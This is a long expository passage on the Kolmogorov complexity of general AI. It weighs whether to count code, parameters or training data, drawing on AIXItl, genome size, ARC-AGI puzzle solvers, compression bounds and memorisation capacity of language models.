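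Hutter shows that AIXItl does at least as well, judged by these figures, as any program within the limits that has such a proof. Yet AIXItl consists only of a fixed procedure and the three limits. If l is 8 million bits (a megabyte), t is a trillion steps and l_P is a billion bits, writing down the three limits takes 93 bits. Estimates of the length of the whole procedure in ordinary code range from one page to about 300 lines. So if a megabyte-long program could do the work of a human scientist within these limits, and a short enough proof backed up its figures, a few hundred lines of code could do that work too.

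AIXItl takes a very long time to run. In each cycle it may have to run about 2^l programs, and when l is 8 million, 2^l is a number with 2.4 million digits. The search through all possible proofs takes even longer, although the agent has to do it only once. Hutter says a direct implementation is possible, at best, for toy environments. He also admits that some programs may act well but be unable to produce a high enough figure to justify their actions, and that for others the proof may be too long or may not exist. AIXItl isn't guaranteed to do as well as any of these programs.

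AIXItl is consistent with Legg's theorem for the same reason as his time-limited predictor. Computing the sequence that contradicts AIXItl's predictions takes up to about 2^l × t steps per cycle, but each candidate program has only t. AIXItl can therefore fail on that sequence and still do as well as every candidate.

Hutter's example of a coded message shows that a short description can require a very long computation. In the RSA encryption system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the two primes can read the messages. "Find the primes, then decrypt" is a short instruction, so AIXI would need very little data to learn it. But if the key is long, finding the primes by any known method on an ordinary computer would take impractically long.

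Programmers have built a scaled-down agent, Monte Carlo AIXI, that runs. It replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of much simpler models that predict from recent inputs, and it samples possible futures instead of going through all of them. The compiled program is about 3 megabytes, almost all of it fast mathematics libraries. It works in toy environments, but it can't tell two faces apart in image files. Unless the data has a very simple structure, it does little better than learning by rote. The 3 megabytes are a fair upper bound on the complexity of this limited agent, but we can't infer from this size how long a program must be to be both general and fast.

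### A program that searches for a superintelligence

Another argument for a small bound needs no theory of intelligence. It relies on the rule that a program's output cannot be much more complex than the program. Suppose somebody has written a test that only a superintelligence can pass. The following program will then find one, if one exists:

1. Set k to 1.
2. List all programs of at most k bits.
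3. Give each of them the test questions, and stop it after 2^k steps.
4. Check the answers. If a program passes, print it and halt.
5. Otherwise, raise k by 1 and go back to step 2.

The step limit prevents a candidate that runs forever from stopping the search from moving on to the next one. The complexity of the resulting program is at most the length of this search program plus a constant. Listing and running candidates takes little code, so the test makes up most of the length. People who make this argument see no reason for the total to exceed a megabyte, and they expect it to be much less.

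The test doesn't have to contain the answers. Checking a formal proof or the factors of a large number is much easier than finding them, so a simple tester can check a far more capable program. The test needs more questions than a short program could store answers to, and a fixed time limit for each answer. Without the limit, the first program to pass might be one that slowly tries every possible answer. Even with it, the program that passes might be good only at the kinds of question that are easy to check.

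Testing for knowledge of the world is a bigger problem, because proofs and factoring test reasoning but not chemistry, languages or an understanding of people. The tester could ask a program to predict the next ten seconds, then check the prediction. But the search would then take in outside data, so its length would no longer limit the complexity of its output. Storing past events in the test would restore the limit, but those records are training data and add to the length. The megabyte figure therefore applies only to a superintelligence that a short program can recognise without observing the world. Somebody who counts only the code can reply that this is enough, since a program that reasons so well could learn chemistry afterwards. A test that also established whether the program would act in people's interests might be much longer.

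Nobody can run this search either. Even if testing a candidate took a single arithmetic operation, the number of operations used to train Apertus would only be enough to test all programs of up to 81 bits, which is about ten characters of text.

AIXItl and the search program are short because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. If "the complexity of general AI" means the length of the shortest program that would eventually succeed, they are good evidence that it is small. They are much weaker evidence about programs that have to finish in a practical amount of time. Hutter rejects the view that intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas, but concedes that in practice designers should provide special-purpose algorithms from the start, to save computing time. Designers could give AIXI these algorithms as its first input instead of putting them in the code, but Hutter says it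 would be cheating to claim that the agent then had none. He concludes that the boundary between implementation and training is "unsharp". This is awkward for anyone who counts only the code, because a programmer can paste a parameter file into the source code as a long list of constants.

### The human genome and the brain

Humans show that a learner can be general and still finish in time. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair counts as one letter, because either half determines the other, and each letter takes 2 bits, because DNA uses four letters. That makes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The more common figure of 750 megabytes comes from rounding to three billion pairs. Most cells carry two copies of the genome, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little information.

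This figure is an upper bound for the design of the brain, and probably a very loose one. The genome also has to specify the liver, the bones and the immune system. Even in the brain, much of the genome deals with making proteins and controlling the concentrations of chemicals, which a computer program doesn't need to do. Lillicrap and Kording add that the sequence is highly redundant, that most of it does not code for proteins, and that most of the roughly 20,000 genes surely hold no information specific to brains. They also warn that we can't know how much information the non-coding parts convey.

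In 2020 Byrnes made what he called a wild guess that a few kilobytes might be enough to specify the neocortex, the brain's large, folded outer part. He thinks it runs the same learning algorithm everywhere. A programmer who already knew that algorithm would mainly need a list of the inborn connections between regions and a set of adjustments for each region, such as the age at which it should stop learning. The figure leaves out the algorithm itself and the inborn functions of other parts of the brain, such as one that makes babies pay attention to speech. A few kilobytes is no more than the additive constant that Bauwens and colleagues guess for ordinary programming languages, so the choice of language could matter as much as the design.

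The amount of information a brain learns seems to be much larger. An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, estimated that they hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or one bit per thousand synapses. He assumed that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that a language model also stores, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that these compress to 10 billion bits. He then multiplied by ten to cover the whole cortex. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about 80 billion bits, and Byrnes thought this rate was probably too high.

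A brain may need a thousand synapses per bit partly because of duplication. An image-recognition program can apply one edge detector to the whole picture, but the visual cortex consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches, and each has to learn to detect edges separately. Byrnes has no equally neat explanation for the rest of the cortex, but he suggests that synapses also do calculations, so a fact involved in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses.

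In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit tenfold, to about a trillion bits, after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which Byrnes estimates is about 3 gigabytes of compressed text, and Peek also knew phone books. Byrnes conceded too that he had been careless about the difference between useful information and storage capacity. A brain may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be true. Other people treat a synapse as roughly equivalent to a parameter in a neural network, which would mean at least 100 trillion bits. Byrnes lists this among the ways he could be badly wrong.

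| Quantity | Bits | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | 6.2 billion | 1 |
| Learned information, 2023 limit | 100 billion | 16 |
| Learned information, 2024 limit | about 1 trillion | 160 |
| One bit per synapse | 100 trillion | 16,000 |

The genome's size and the two limits on learned information are upper bounds, so the true ratios could be different. But if what people learn comes anywhere near the limits, most of what an adult knows cannot have come from the genome. This is the best evidence for counting only the code, because a design about half a per cent the size of Apertus's parameters is enough to learn languages, physics and law. Human learning is weaker evidence that the code can be as short as a megabyte, since it fits equally well with a general learner that needs hundreds of megabytes of design.

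### What the genome leaves out

A genome does not learn on its own. It needs an egg cell to read it, a womb to grow in and a body that supplies experience. A defender of the code count can compare the cell to an interpreter, which adds only a constant. The comparison is reasonable if the cell contains little information specific to brains. That is plausible but hard to measure, because parents pass on more than a DNA sequence, including chemical marks that affect which genes are active. The body also provides protection. Hutter points out that a robot that learns everything from scratch may run out of battery before it has learned to recharge. Animals survive this stage through reflexes encoded in the genome and through parental care, which comes from outside the young animal.

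Education is harder to treat as a constant. Children learn to read, calculate and write programs from material that other people have prepared over centuries, and this material closely resembles training data. The human comparison therefore can't settle whether to count the data. A person's schooling and a model's training text should be treated the same way, so anyone who counts the text should also add schooling to the 775 megabytes.

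A good reply to this is that culture came from people with much the same genome as ours, who began without books or mathematics and had no teacher to supply them. The genome and the natural world were sufficient, but it took billions of people and many thousands of years. If general AI means a program that could eventually work out science for itself, the reply succeeds and schooling is only a short cut. If it means a system that can do a chemist's job after a few months of training, the short cut is essential, and a large amount of human text is the only one anybody has found so far.

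Another objection is that counting the genome leaves out the search that produced it. Evolution tested an immense number of organisms, and a programmer who wants an equally good design has no such record to draw on. The reply is that complexity measures the result, not the work of finding it. A 775-megabyte genome contains at most 775 megabytes of information, however many organisms evolution tested. Some people compare evolution to training a neural network, which would make the genome a set of learned parameters instead of code, but the same bound applies.

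The search for a design still matters to anyone who has to build the system. Some viruses have overlapping genes, which saves space, but closely related species can have genomes of very different sizes for no apparent reason. The extra DNA may make a genome more robust, or easier for evolution to improve. Similarly, engineers can often shrink a trained neural network tenfold with little loss, but they usually have to train the large one first. The shortest design that works may be one that neither evolution nor engineers could have found directly.

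Hutter considers the more extreme possibility that evolution wrote something like Chaitin's constant into our genes, and that this guides human reasoning. Intelligence would then be complicated, and an AI that started from a short program might need far too long to catch up. Ebtekar and colleagues' result makes this unlikely if evolution is a computable process with random mutations, because no small program can create information of that kind. Evolution could still have found facts that a short program could in principle work out, but only with about as much computation as evolution used.

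The last objection is that a researcher's hundred lines depend on libraries and hardware. They call software such as PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library whose optimiser adjusts the parameters. Byrnes doesn't think the size of PyTorch is relevant, because nobody has to write it again for the next project. That is correct for design effort, but a strict count of Kolmogorov complexity does include libraries, and they make up nearly all of Monte Carlo AIXI's 3 megabytes. Even so, only the functions that run should count, and the hardware adds very little, since a universal program can be as short as Tromp's 425 bits. Most of the complexity of a modern chip makes it faster without enabling it to compute anything new.

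### Solving puzzles without pretraining

Most systems that use little code learn from large amounts of data, so they don't show what the code can do by itself. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, removed nearly all the data. They worked on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a green line extends until it meets a red line, turning whenever it hits a wall. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

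Their system, CompressARC, treats each puzzle as a compression problem. It looks for a short program that prints all the grids of the puzzle and may print anything in place of the missing answer. A program that has captured the rule can be shorter than one that lists every cell, and it will tend to fill in the missing grid correctly. Trying all programs is infeasible, so Liao and Gu fix most of the program in advance and adjust the rest:

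1. Start a small neural network with random parameters.
2. Feed it a block of random numbers. The network returns a probability for every colour in every cell, including the cells of the missing grid.
3. Add up two costs: the bits needed to specify the random numbers, and the bits needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids.
4. Adjust the parameters and the distribution of the random numbers so that the total falls.
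5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 2,000 rounds, then read off the missing grid.

The network has 76,000 parameters and starts afresh on each puzzle, so it learns nothing from the others. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up about 150 kilobytes, while even a large puzzle takes up only a few kilobytes. The result is therefore not literally a short program, although the method borrows the principle. One puzzle takes about 20 minutes on a single gaming graphics card, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the contest in which CompressARC won third prize for papers.

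With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the easier training puzzles. A more conventional network that also trained on only one puzzle at a time solved 0.75 per cent of the evaluation set. Liao and Gu examined what the system had stored for a puzzle about colouring boxes by position. Only four of its 18 blocks of numbers still contained information. They included the positions of the dividing lines and a table that matched each direction with a colour, which is essentially the rule. The system failed at some other tasks, such as continuing a pattern over a long distance.

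Liao and Gu describe the architecture as heavily engineered. They designed the network so that swapping colours, reordering the examples, or rotating or mirroring the grids changes its output in the same way. They also gave it operations that suit these puzzles, such as shifting a picture by one cell. The program never trained on the official training puzzles, but its designers used them to improve these features, so some information from the training set reached the code. A count of the code includes that information, but its presence makes CompressARC a less clear example of what a short general learner can do without data. The design is also limited to coloured grids.

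Later work makes the comparison with data clearer. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the ARC puzzles alone, with the test answers hidden. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Frieder's agents write programs that transform the grids, test those programs and revise the answers.

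| System | Learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search for rules | nothing | 40% | – |
| CompressARC | the puzzle itself | 20% | – |
| Small transformer | ARC puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2024) | internet-scale data | 87.5% | – |
| Agents using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | a pretrained language model's corpus | – | 87.22% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. A search that learns nothing scored 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, so a moderate score on that test proves little. The gap between 7 and 87 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 is too large for the choice of puzzles to explain. The data may not account for all of it, because the pretrained system also used vastly more computing power.

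Pretrained models have also done well on ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,000. Frieder's system scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. It records confirmed rules and failed hypotheses in files as it plays, and does not train on the test games. The contest allowed no internet access, so the system's parameters had to be stored locally. To fit them onto the permitted hardware, Frieder removed part of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter. At that rate, the original 176 billion parameters would take up 66 gigabytes, and a count of the code alone would exclude all of the parameters.

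## The case for counting the parameters

Frieder's agents worked out every answer using their own code and the language model's stored parameters. They had no copy of the training text, so deleting every copy beforehand would not have changed any answer. People who count the parameters conclude that the trained model is the program that predicts, so a limit on predictors should be based on the trained model's complexity. Legg's theorem allows this because it covers any predictor, however it was produced.

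Counting the code or the data also makes the limit depend on a system's history. Suppose one laboratory trains a network and another copies only the finished file. The two systems give the same answer to every question, so any limit on what they can predict must be the same for both. Only the first laboratory has a training program and a corpus, but K(trained model) is the same for both systems.

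This argument supports counting the complexity of the trained model, which may be much smaller than its file. The 141-gigabyte size of Apertus is an upper bound on its complexity, and researchers have found several ways to lower such bounds.

### Two-part codes

A two-part code describes data by first stating a model and then using it to encode the data. For example, listing the results of a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time takes a million bits. If the sender first states the bias, both sides can use a code that gives shorter descriptions to more likely sequences, and the results take about 469,000 bits. Ten binary digits are enough for the bias, because the rounding adds at most about 2 bits to the second part. Ten more digits would add 10 bits to the first part and remove at most about 2 from the second.

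Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, write the total length as

L = −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X; h).

Here h is the model, and α(h) is the probability the sender and receiver agreed in advance to assign to it. X stands for the inputs, which both of them have, and Y for the answers the sender wants to transmit. The last term is small if the model gives the correct answers a high probability. An answer with a probability of one half takes 1 bit to send, and one with a probability of 1/1024 takes 10 bits. For a language model, the answer is the next token and the input is the text before it.

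Compression contests use the same accounting. In the Hutter Prize, entrants compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and their score includes the size of the program that unpacks the file. Otherwise, an entrant could put the whole text into the program and submit an empty file. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) accepts that, strictly speaking, a language model's parameters should be counted too, since nobody can recover the text without them.

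Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, measured the effect of this charge on enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. They counted 2 bytes per parameter. The figures are compressed size as a percentage of original size:

| Compressor | Parameters free | Parameters charged |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
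| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |

Llama 2 compresses the text far better than the ordinary compressors if its parameters are not counted, but when they are, the result is 14 times the size of the original. It had probably also seen much of Wikipedia in training, the kind of advantage the contest rule is meant to remove. The small transformer compresses the text better than LZMA2 even when its parameters are counted, but it had trained on the first tenth of the same file. It also more than doubled the size of image data, while Llama 2 reduced images to 53.4 per cent of their original size, better than the image format PNG at 58.5 per cent.

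Delétang and colleagues conclude that the amount of data strictly limits how large a model can usefully be for compression. The figure of 1,408.9 per cent therefore depends heavily on the choice of one gigabyte. If Llama 2 kept its rate of 8.9 per cent, it would compress better than LZMA2 after about 100 gigabytes of text, even with its parameters counted. On a corpus like the one for Apertus, roughly 60 terabytes, 141 gigabytes of parameters would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the compression rate. Counting parameters is right when measuring how much information a system contains, but a one-gigabyte test is weak evidence about models that learned from terabytes.

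### Shrinking a trained model

Most of the digits in a parameter file are like the extra digits of the coin's bias. Ordinary compressors can't remove them, because they look random and the compressor must reproduce them exactly. When Delétang and colleagues compressed the parameters of a 38-million-parameter transformer, gzip reduced the file only to 92.2 per cent of its original size, and LZMA2 to 89.1 per cent. Methods that can change the parameters shrink them much further.

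Quantisation rounds each parameter to one of a few values. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues report in *Requential Coding* (2026) that the best methods reach 4 bits per parameter or less with only a minor loss in performance. At 4 bits, a model the size of Apertus would take up 35 gigabytes. Pruning sets parameters to zero if they contribute little. Low-rank methods replace a large table of numbers with the product of two thin ones. A table of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67 million entries, but two thin tables with a shared inner dimension of 64 have only about a million in total. Distillation trains a smaller or simpler network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher.

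The savings are greatest when the receiver already has a related model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, in which adjusting 200 numbers was enough to adapt it to a new task with 90 per cent of the performance of full retraining. Those 200 numbers bound the conditional complexity of the adapted model given the original. They leave out what RoBERTa had already learned, just as K(parameters | data) leaves out the corpus.

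All these methods describe a predictor slightly different from the original. A 35-gigabyte file bounds the complexity of the rounded network, but recovering the original would also require the missing digits. Whether the difference matters depends on the task. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on invented facts until they could hold no more. Rounding to 8 bits did no damage, but rounding to 4 bits cut the stored knowledge from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. So a model can lose about two thirds of its facts at a precision that engineers consider nearly harmless for predicting ordinary text.

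### What a short description guarantees

Compressed size also matters in learning theory, where it limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The standard formula is

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

- R(h) is the expected loss of model h on new data from the same source.
- R̂(h) is its average loss on the training data.
- Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss on one example.
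- L(h) is the length of the model's description in bits, in a code where every description marks its own end.
- m is the number of independent training examples.
- δ is the probability that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee false.

The proof has three steps:

1. For a single model chosen in advance, the probability that the training loss is too low by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²/Δ²).
2. Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all possible models at once. Allow each model a failure probability of δ × 2^−L(h). In a code where descriptions mark their own end, these shares add up to no more than δ.
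3. Set the probability in step 1 equal to the share in step 2 and solve for t. The result is the square-root term.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a model that fits into a megabyte and is trained on a billion examples has, with 99 per cent certainty, an error rate on new data at most 5.3 percentage points above its training error. For a model of 141 gigabytes, the formula allows a gap of almost 2,000 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. A short model has a tighter bound because there are few short models, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large sample by luck.

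This formula gives a better guarantee when complexity is low. That is consistent with Legg's theorem, which requires high complexity, because Legg's guarantee covers every sequence up to some complexity, while the formula covers a single source of data and takes the training loss as given. If a ten-bit model predicts its training data badly, the formula guarantees only that it will predict new data about as badly.

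### Bounds for language models

Two obstacles kept researchers from applying the formula to language models. First, the loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives the correct token approaches zero, so Δ has no finite value. Second, the formula requires independent examples. Words in a document depend on each other, so m has to be the number of documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

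Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, got past both obstacles and produced the first bounds for pretrained language models that are better than random guessing. To limit the loss, they mixed a small share of uniform guessing into every prediction. With a share of 1 per cent and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, no token can cost more than about 22 bits. To make the models small enough, they devised a training method called SubLoRA:

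1. Generate random starting parameters from a seed and keep them fixed.
2. For selected tables of parameters, allow only a low-rank correction, the product of two thin tables.
3. Don't adjust the entries of the thin tables individually. Train a much shorter list of numbers, and let a fixed random projection, also generated from a seed, spread the list over all the entries.
4. Round the numbers in the list and compress them.

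The receiver needs only the seed and the compressed list. The best bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The method gave meaningful bounds for models of up to 849 million parameters, and the larger models were more compressible than the smaller ones. But the compression was so severe that the model with the best bound wrote ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, replaced documents with tokens. They used an inequality that allows each item in a sequence to depend on earlier ones, so m could be the number of tokens. With so many more data points, mild compression was enough. GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained normally and quantised afterwards, received a bound of 7.61 bits, while SubLoRA reached 10.49 under the same token-based formula. The method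 also worked for models that people actually used, here in 2-bit versions with 1.2 trillion tokens of text:

| Model | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Guaranteed error rate of first guess |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2 70B | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The guarantee covers only new continuations of contexts in the data set, not new contexts. The 70-billion-parameter model also predicts text best but has the worst guarantee in the table, because at 2 bits per parameter its description is ten times as long as the smallest model's.

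The number of bits per training token determines how tight such a bound can be. The Apertus file has 0.075 bits per token. At that ratio, the token-based formula would limit the gap between the model's training error and expected error to about 16 percentage points, even without compression. So a large parameter file doesn't rule out a guarantee if the corpus is large enough.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues improved the formula itself. In their version, the leading term is proportional to the number of bits per token instead of its square root, which makes the term much smaller when that number is small. For a typical model with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, they calculated a possible gap of about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). Such a model has a training loss of around 2 nats, while random guessing gives a loss of about 11. They then tested Pythia, a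 family of open models trained on the same public text, at 4 bits per parameter. This time the guarantee improved with model size, as actual performance does. They also estimated that the information in these models grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count, but they had no code of that length.

Qiu and colleagues supplied a real code with requential coding, a form of distillation in which the student generates its own training text. The sender and the receiver each have a copy of the student, and they proceed as follows:

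1. Both copies generate the same numbered list of candidate texts from a shared seed.
2. The sender's teacher model, which is learning from real data, picks one candidate. The selection rule makes the accepted texts look like samples from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits only the number of the accepted text.
4. Both copies of the student train on that text, and the process starts again.

If student and teacher already agree, almost any candidate is suitable, so the number takes very few bits. The sender transmits only the information that the teacher has and the student lacks. For language models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the total came to roughly 1 bit per parameter. Among models with the same loss, those with more parameters had shorter descriptions. The resulting guarantees were stronger than those from a hypothetical 4-bit rounding that did not worsen the model,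 and they improved as the models grew.

At 1 bit per parameter, a model of Apertus's size would have a complexity of at most 9 gigabytes. However, Apertus was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, over ten times as many as the models in these tests, so its complexity may well be higher. The code also describes the student exactly but the teacher only approximately, so it doesn't bound the complexity of a model already trained in the usual way.

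Testing the model on data it has never seen is a simpler way to get a guarantee. With 10,000 fresh examples, the measured error rate is at most 1.5 percentage points too low, with 99 per cent certainty, whatever the model's size. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares compression bounds with bounds from these held-out tests, using small add-ons for language models that grade answers. The compression bounds gave better guarantees for shorter add-ons. The held-out bounds were about the same for add-ons that performed equally well, even when their lengths differed by a factor of a thousand. This is an advantage for somebody who only wants to know how well a model will do, though the paper treats it as a limitation. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why training works, because a model that is short relative to its data can't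 have fitted the data by memorising it.

### Bits per parameter

Researchers can also measure how much a network holds by filling it up. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on their invented facts, showing each fact 1,000 times, and found that networks of many designs stored 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain.

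In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues separate what a model has memorised about a particular dataset from what it has learned about the process that produced the data. They remove the second component by training on random data, which has no pattern to learn. If a random dataset takes a billion bits to list, but only 600 million bits to encode using a trained model, the model must have stored the other 400 million. They trained hundreds of transformers, from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of increasing size, and storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then memorised less as they began to generalise.

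*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats these results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and uses factual recall to estimate the size of models whose makers don't disclose it. But the figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers memorising randomly assigned labels. In 96 training runs at six network widths, it found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

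| Measure | Bits per parameter | For 70.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file | 16 | 141 GB |
| Random data (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 32 GB |
| Invented facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 18 GB |
| Random labels, small transformers | 0.78 | 7 GB |

Even at the highest rate, Apertus could store only about a thousandth of the 255 trillion bits in its tokenised training set, so it must have discarded or condensed nearly all of the data.

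These measurements are of capacity, so they don't establish how much of it a model trained on text uses. But for a network that has memorised random data, they provide a rare lower bound on complexity. Suppose experimenters create a dataset by tossing coins, and using the trained network shortens the dataset's encoding by M bits. The network and the remaining bits together describe the dataset. Since almost no series of tosses has a description much shorter than itself, the network's complexity is almost certainly at least M, minus a small constant. For 1.5 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each, M is 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the argument shows that high complexity is overwhelmingly likely without proving it for a specific string.

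Such a network is nearly as complex as the human genome could be, but it can only output memorised noise. Anyone who counts parameters therefore has to accept that training on random labels raises the count without adding any useful ability. The count also becomes hard to interpret if the experimenters generate the noise with a short program and a seed. The network then stores just as many bits per parameter, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, because the program, the seed and the training code can reproduce it (hardware noise aside). An ordinary compressor would not find this short description.

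Lotfi and colleagues found that compression can partly separate a model's memorised facts from its ability to recognise patterns. They trained GPT-2 models on sequences of integers, some produced by short arithmetic expressions and others drawn at random. As they rounded the parameters more coarsely, the models' recall of the random sequences fell much faster than their recall of the structured ones. Most of the bits in a full model may therefore store facts, while its ability to recognise patterns may need far fewer. A complexity figure for the whole model doesn't distinguish between the two.

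### From parameters to the function they compute

Parameters can be redundant in ways that depend on the whole network. Urdshals and colleagues measure this redundancy with the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the region of nearly equally good parameter settings shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. If each of d parameters matters independently, λ is d/2. If some combinations of parameter changes have no effect, λ is smaller. They prove that, under certain conditions, there is a two-part code that is longer than the ideal code for n data points by about λ log n. For the coin, λ is one half, so with a million data points the excess is about 10 bits, the same precision that was enough for its bias.

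To test the idea, Urdshals and colleagues looked for the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many stages of training. Over much of training, this limit rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). Models became less compressible as training went on, as expected if they were absorbing information. The result is good evidence that λ and compressibility measure the same thing, but it doesn't give a reliable size in bits. The estimates of λ are sensitive to their settings, and nobody knows the true values for large transformers. A loss increase of 0.5 is also substantial, since it cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 40 per cent.

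A recent theorem connects parameters to Kolmogorov complexity itself. Engineers often train networks with weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

Here f is the function the network computes, and θ is the list of the network's parameters. The expression ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the parameters' absolute values, each raised to a power p of at least 1, and δ is the spacing between permitted values. If every non-zero parameter equals δ, the left side is the number of non-zero parameters. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit. The minimum norm is not equal to K(f), despite the paper's title. The logarithm appears because the position of a non-zero parameter in the table also carries information, so each non-zero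 parameter can encode more bits as the table grows.

The proof makes these assumptions:

- The network is a transformer that applies the same block of layers over and over, for as many steps as it needs, and its working memory grows by one position per step.
- All parameters are multiples of a fixed δ and stay below a fixed maximum, while the calculations between them are exact.
- The function f gives an answer for every input, and the network computes it perfectly.
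- The minimum covers all networks of this type, of any size, and not just those that training would find.

A standard language model with a fixed number of layers and a fixed context window doesn't meet the first condition. Musat also says that the result concerns only the best possible networks and leaves out the dynamics of training. The approach to the limit is slow. For a function with a complexity of a billion bits, the formula gives 33 million non-zero parameters, but the construction in the proof uses about 97 million. One half of the proof does apply to every network of this type. It turns the network into a program whose length depends on the norm of the parameters instead of their number. A huge network with a small norm therefore computes a simple function, which further supports measuring the trained model by something other than its file size.

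### Small models that training does not find

Shaw and colleagues show how far the best description can be from the one that training finds. They first prove that, in the limit of unlimited time and memory, transformers have two-part codes as short as any other two-part code, up to a constant. In the proof, they configure a transformer as an interpreter and store a program in the entries for a series of extra input tokens. The description length of the parameters is then the length of that program. Running a real network this way would be very inefficient, so they also derive a practical training objective that adds an estimate of the parameters' description length to the usual loss.

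They tried the objective on a small algorithmic task for which they had built a network by hand. This network was highly compressible and generalised well, and the objective correctly favoured it. But standard training methods, starting from random parameters, failed to find any such solution.

As with the genome, the difficulty of finding a predictor doesn't change its complexity, so Legg's theorem is unaffected. But compressed size is a poor guide to what it takes to build a system, because engineers usually have to train a large network before they can shrink it. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, too, larger networks had shorter descriptions at a given loss, so getting the shortest description required training more parameters. The receiver of a requential code can rebuild the student without the teacher or the real text, but the sender needs both to choose the messages.

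## The case for counting the training data

People who count the training data point out that even in requential coding, the teacher has to learn from real text. A program can't add more than its own complexity to whatever it processes, so a megabyte of training code without data can't produce parameters with much more than a megabyte of complexity, however long it runs. If a finished model contains gigabytes of information about laws, proteins and celebrities, nearly all of it must have come from the data, since the seed and hardware noise add no such knowledge.

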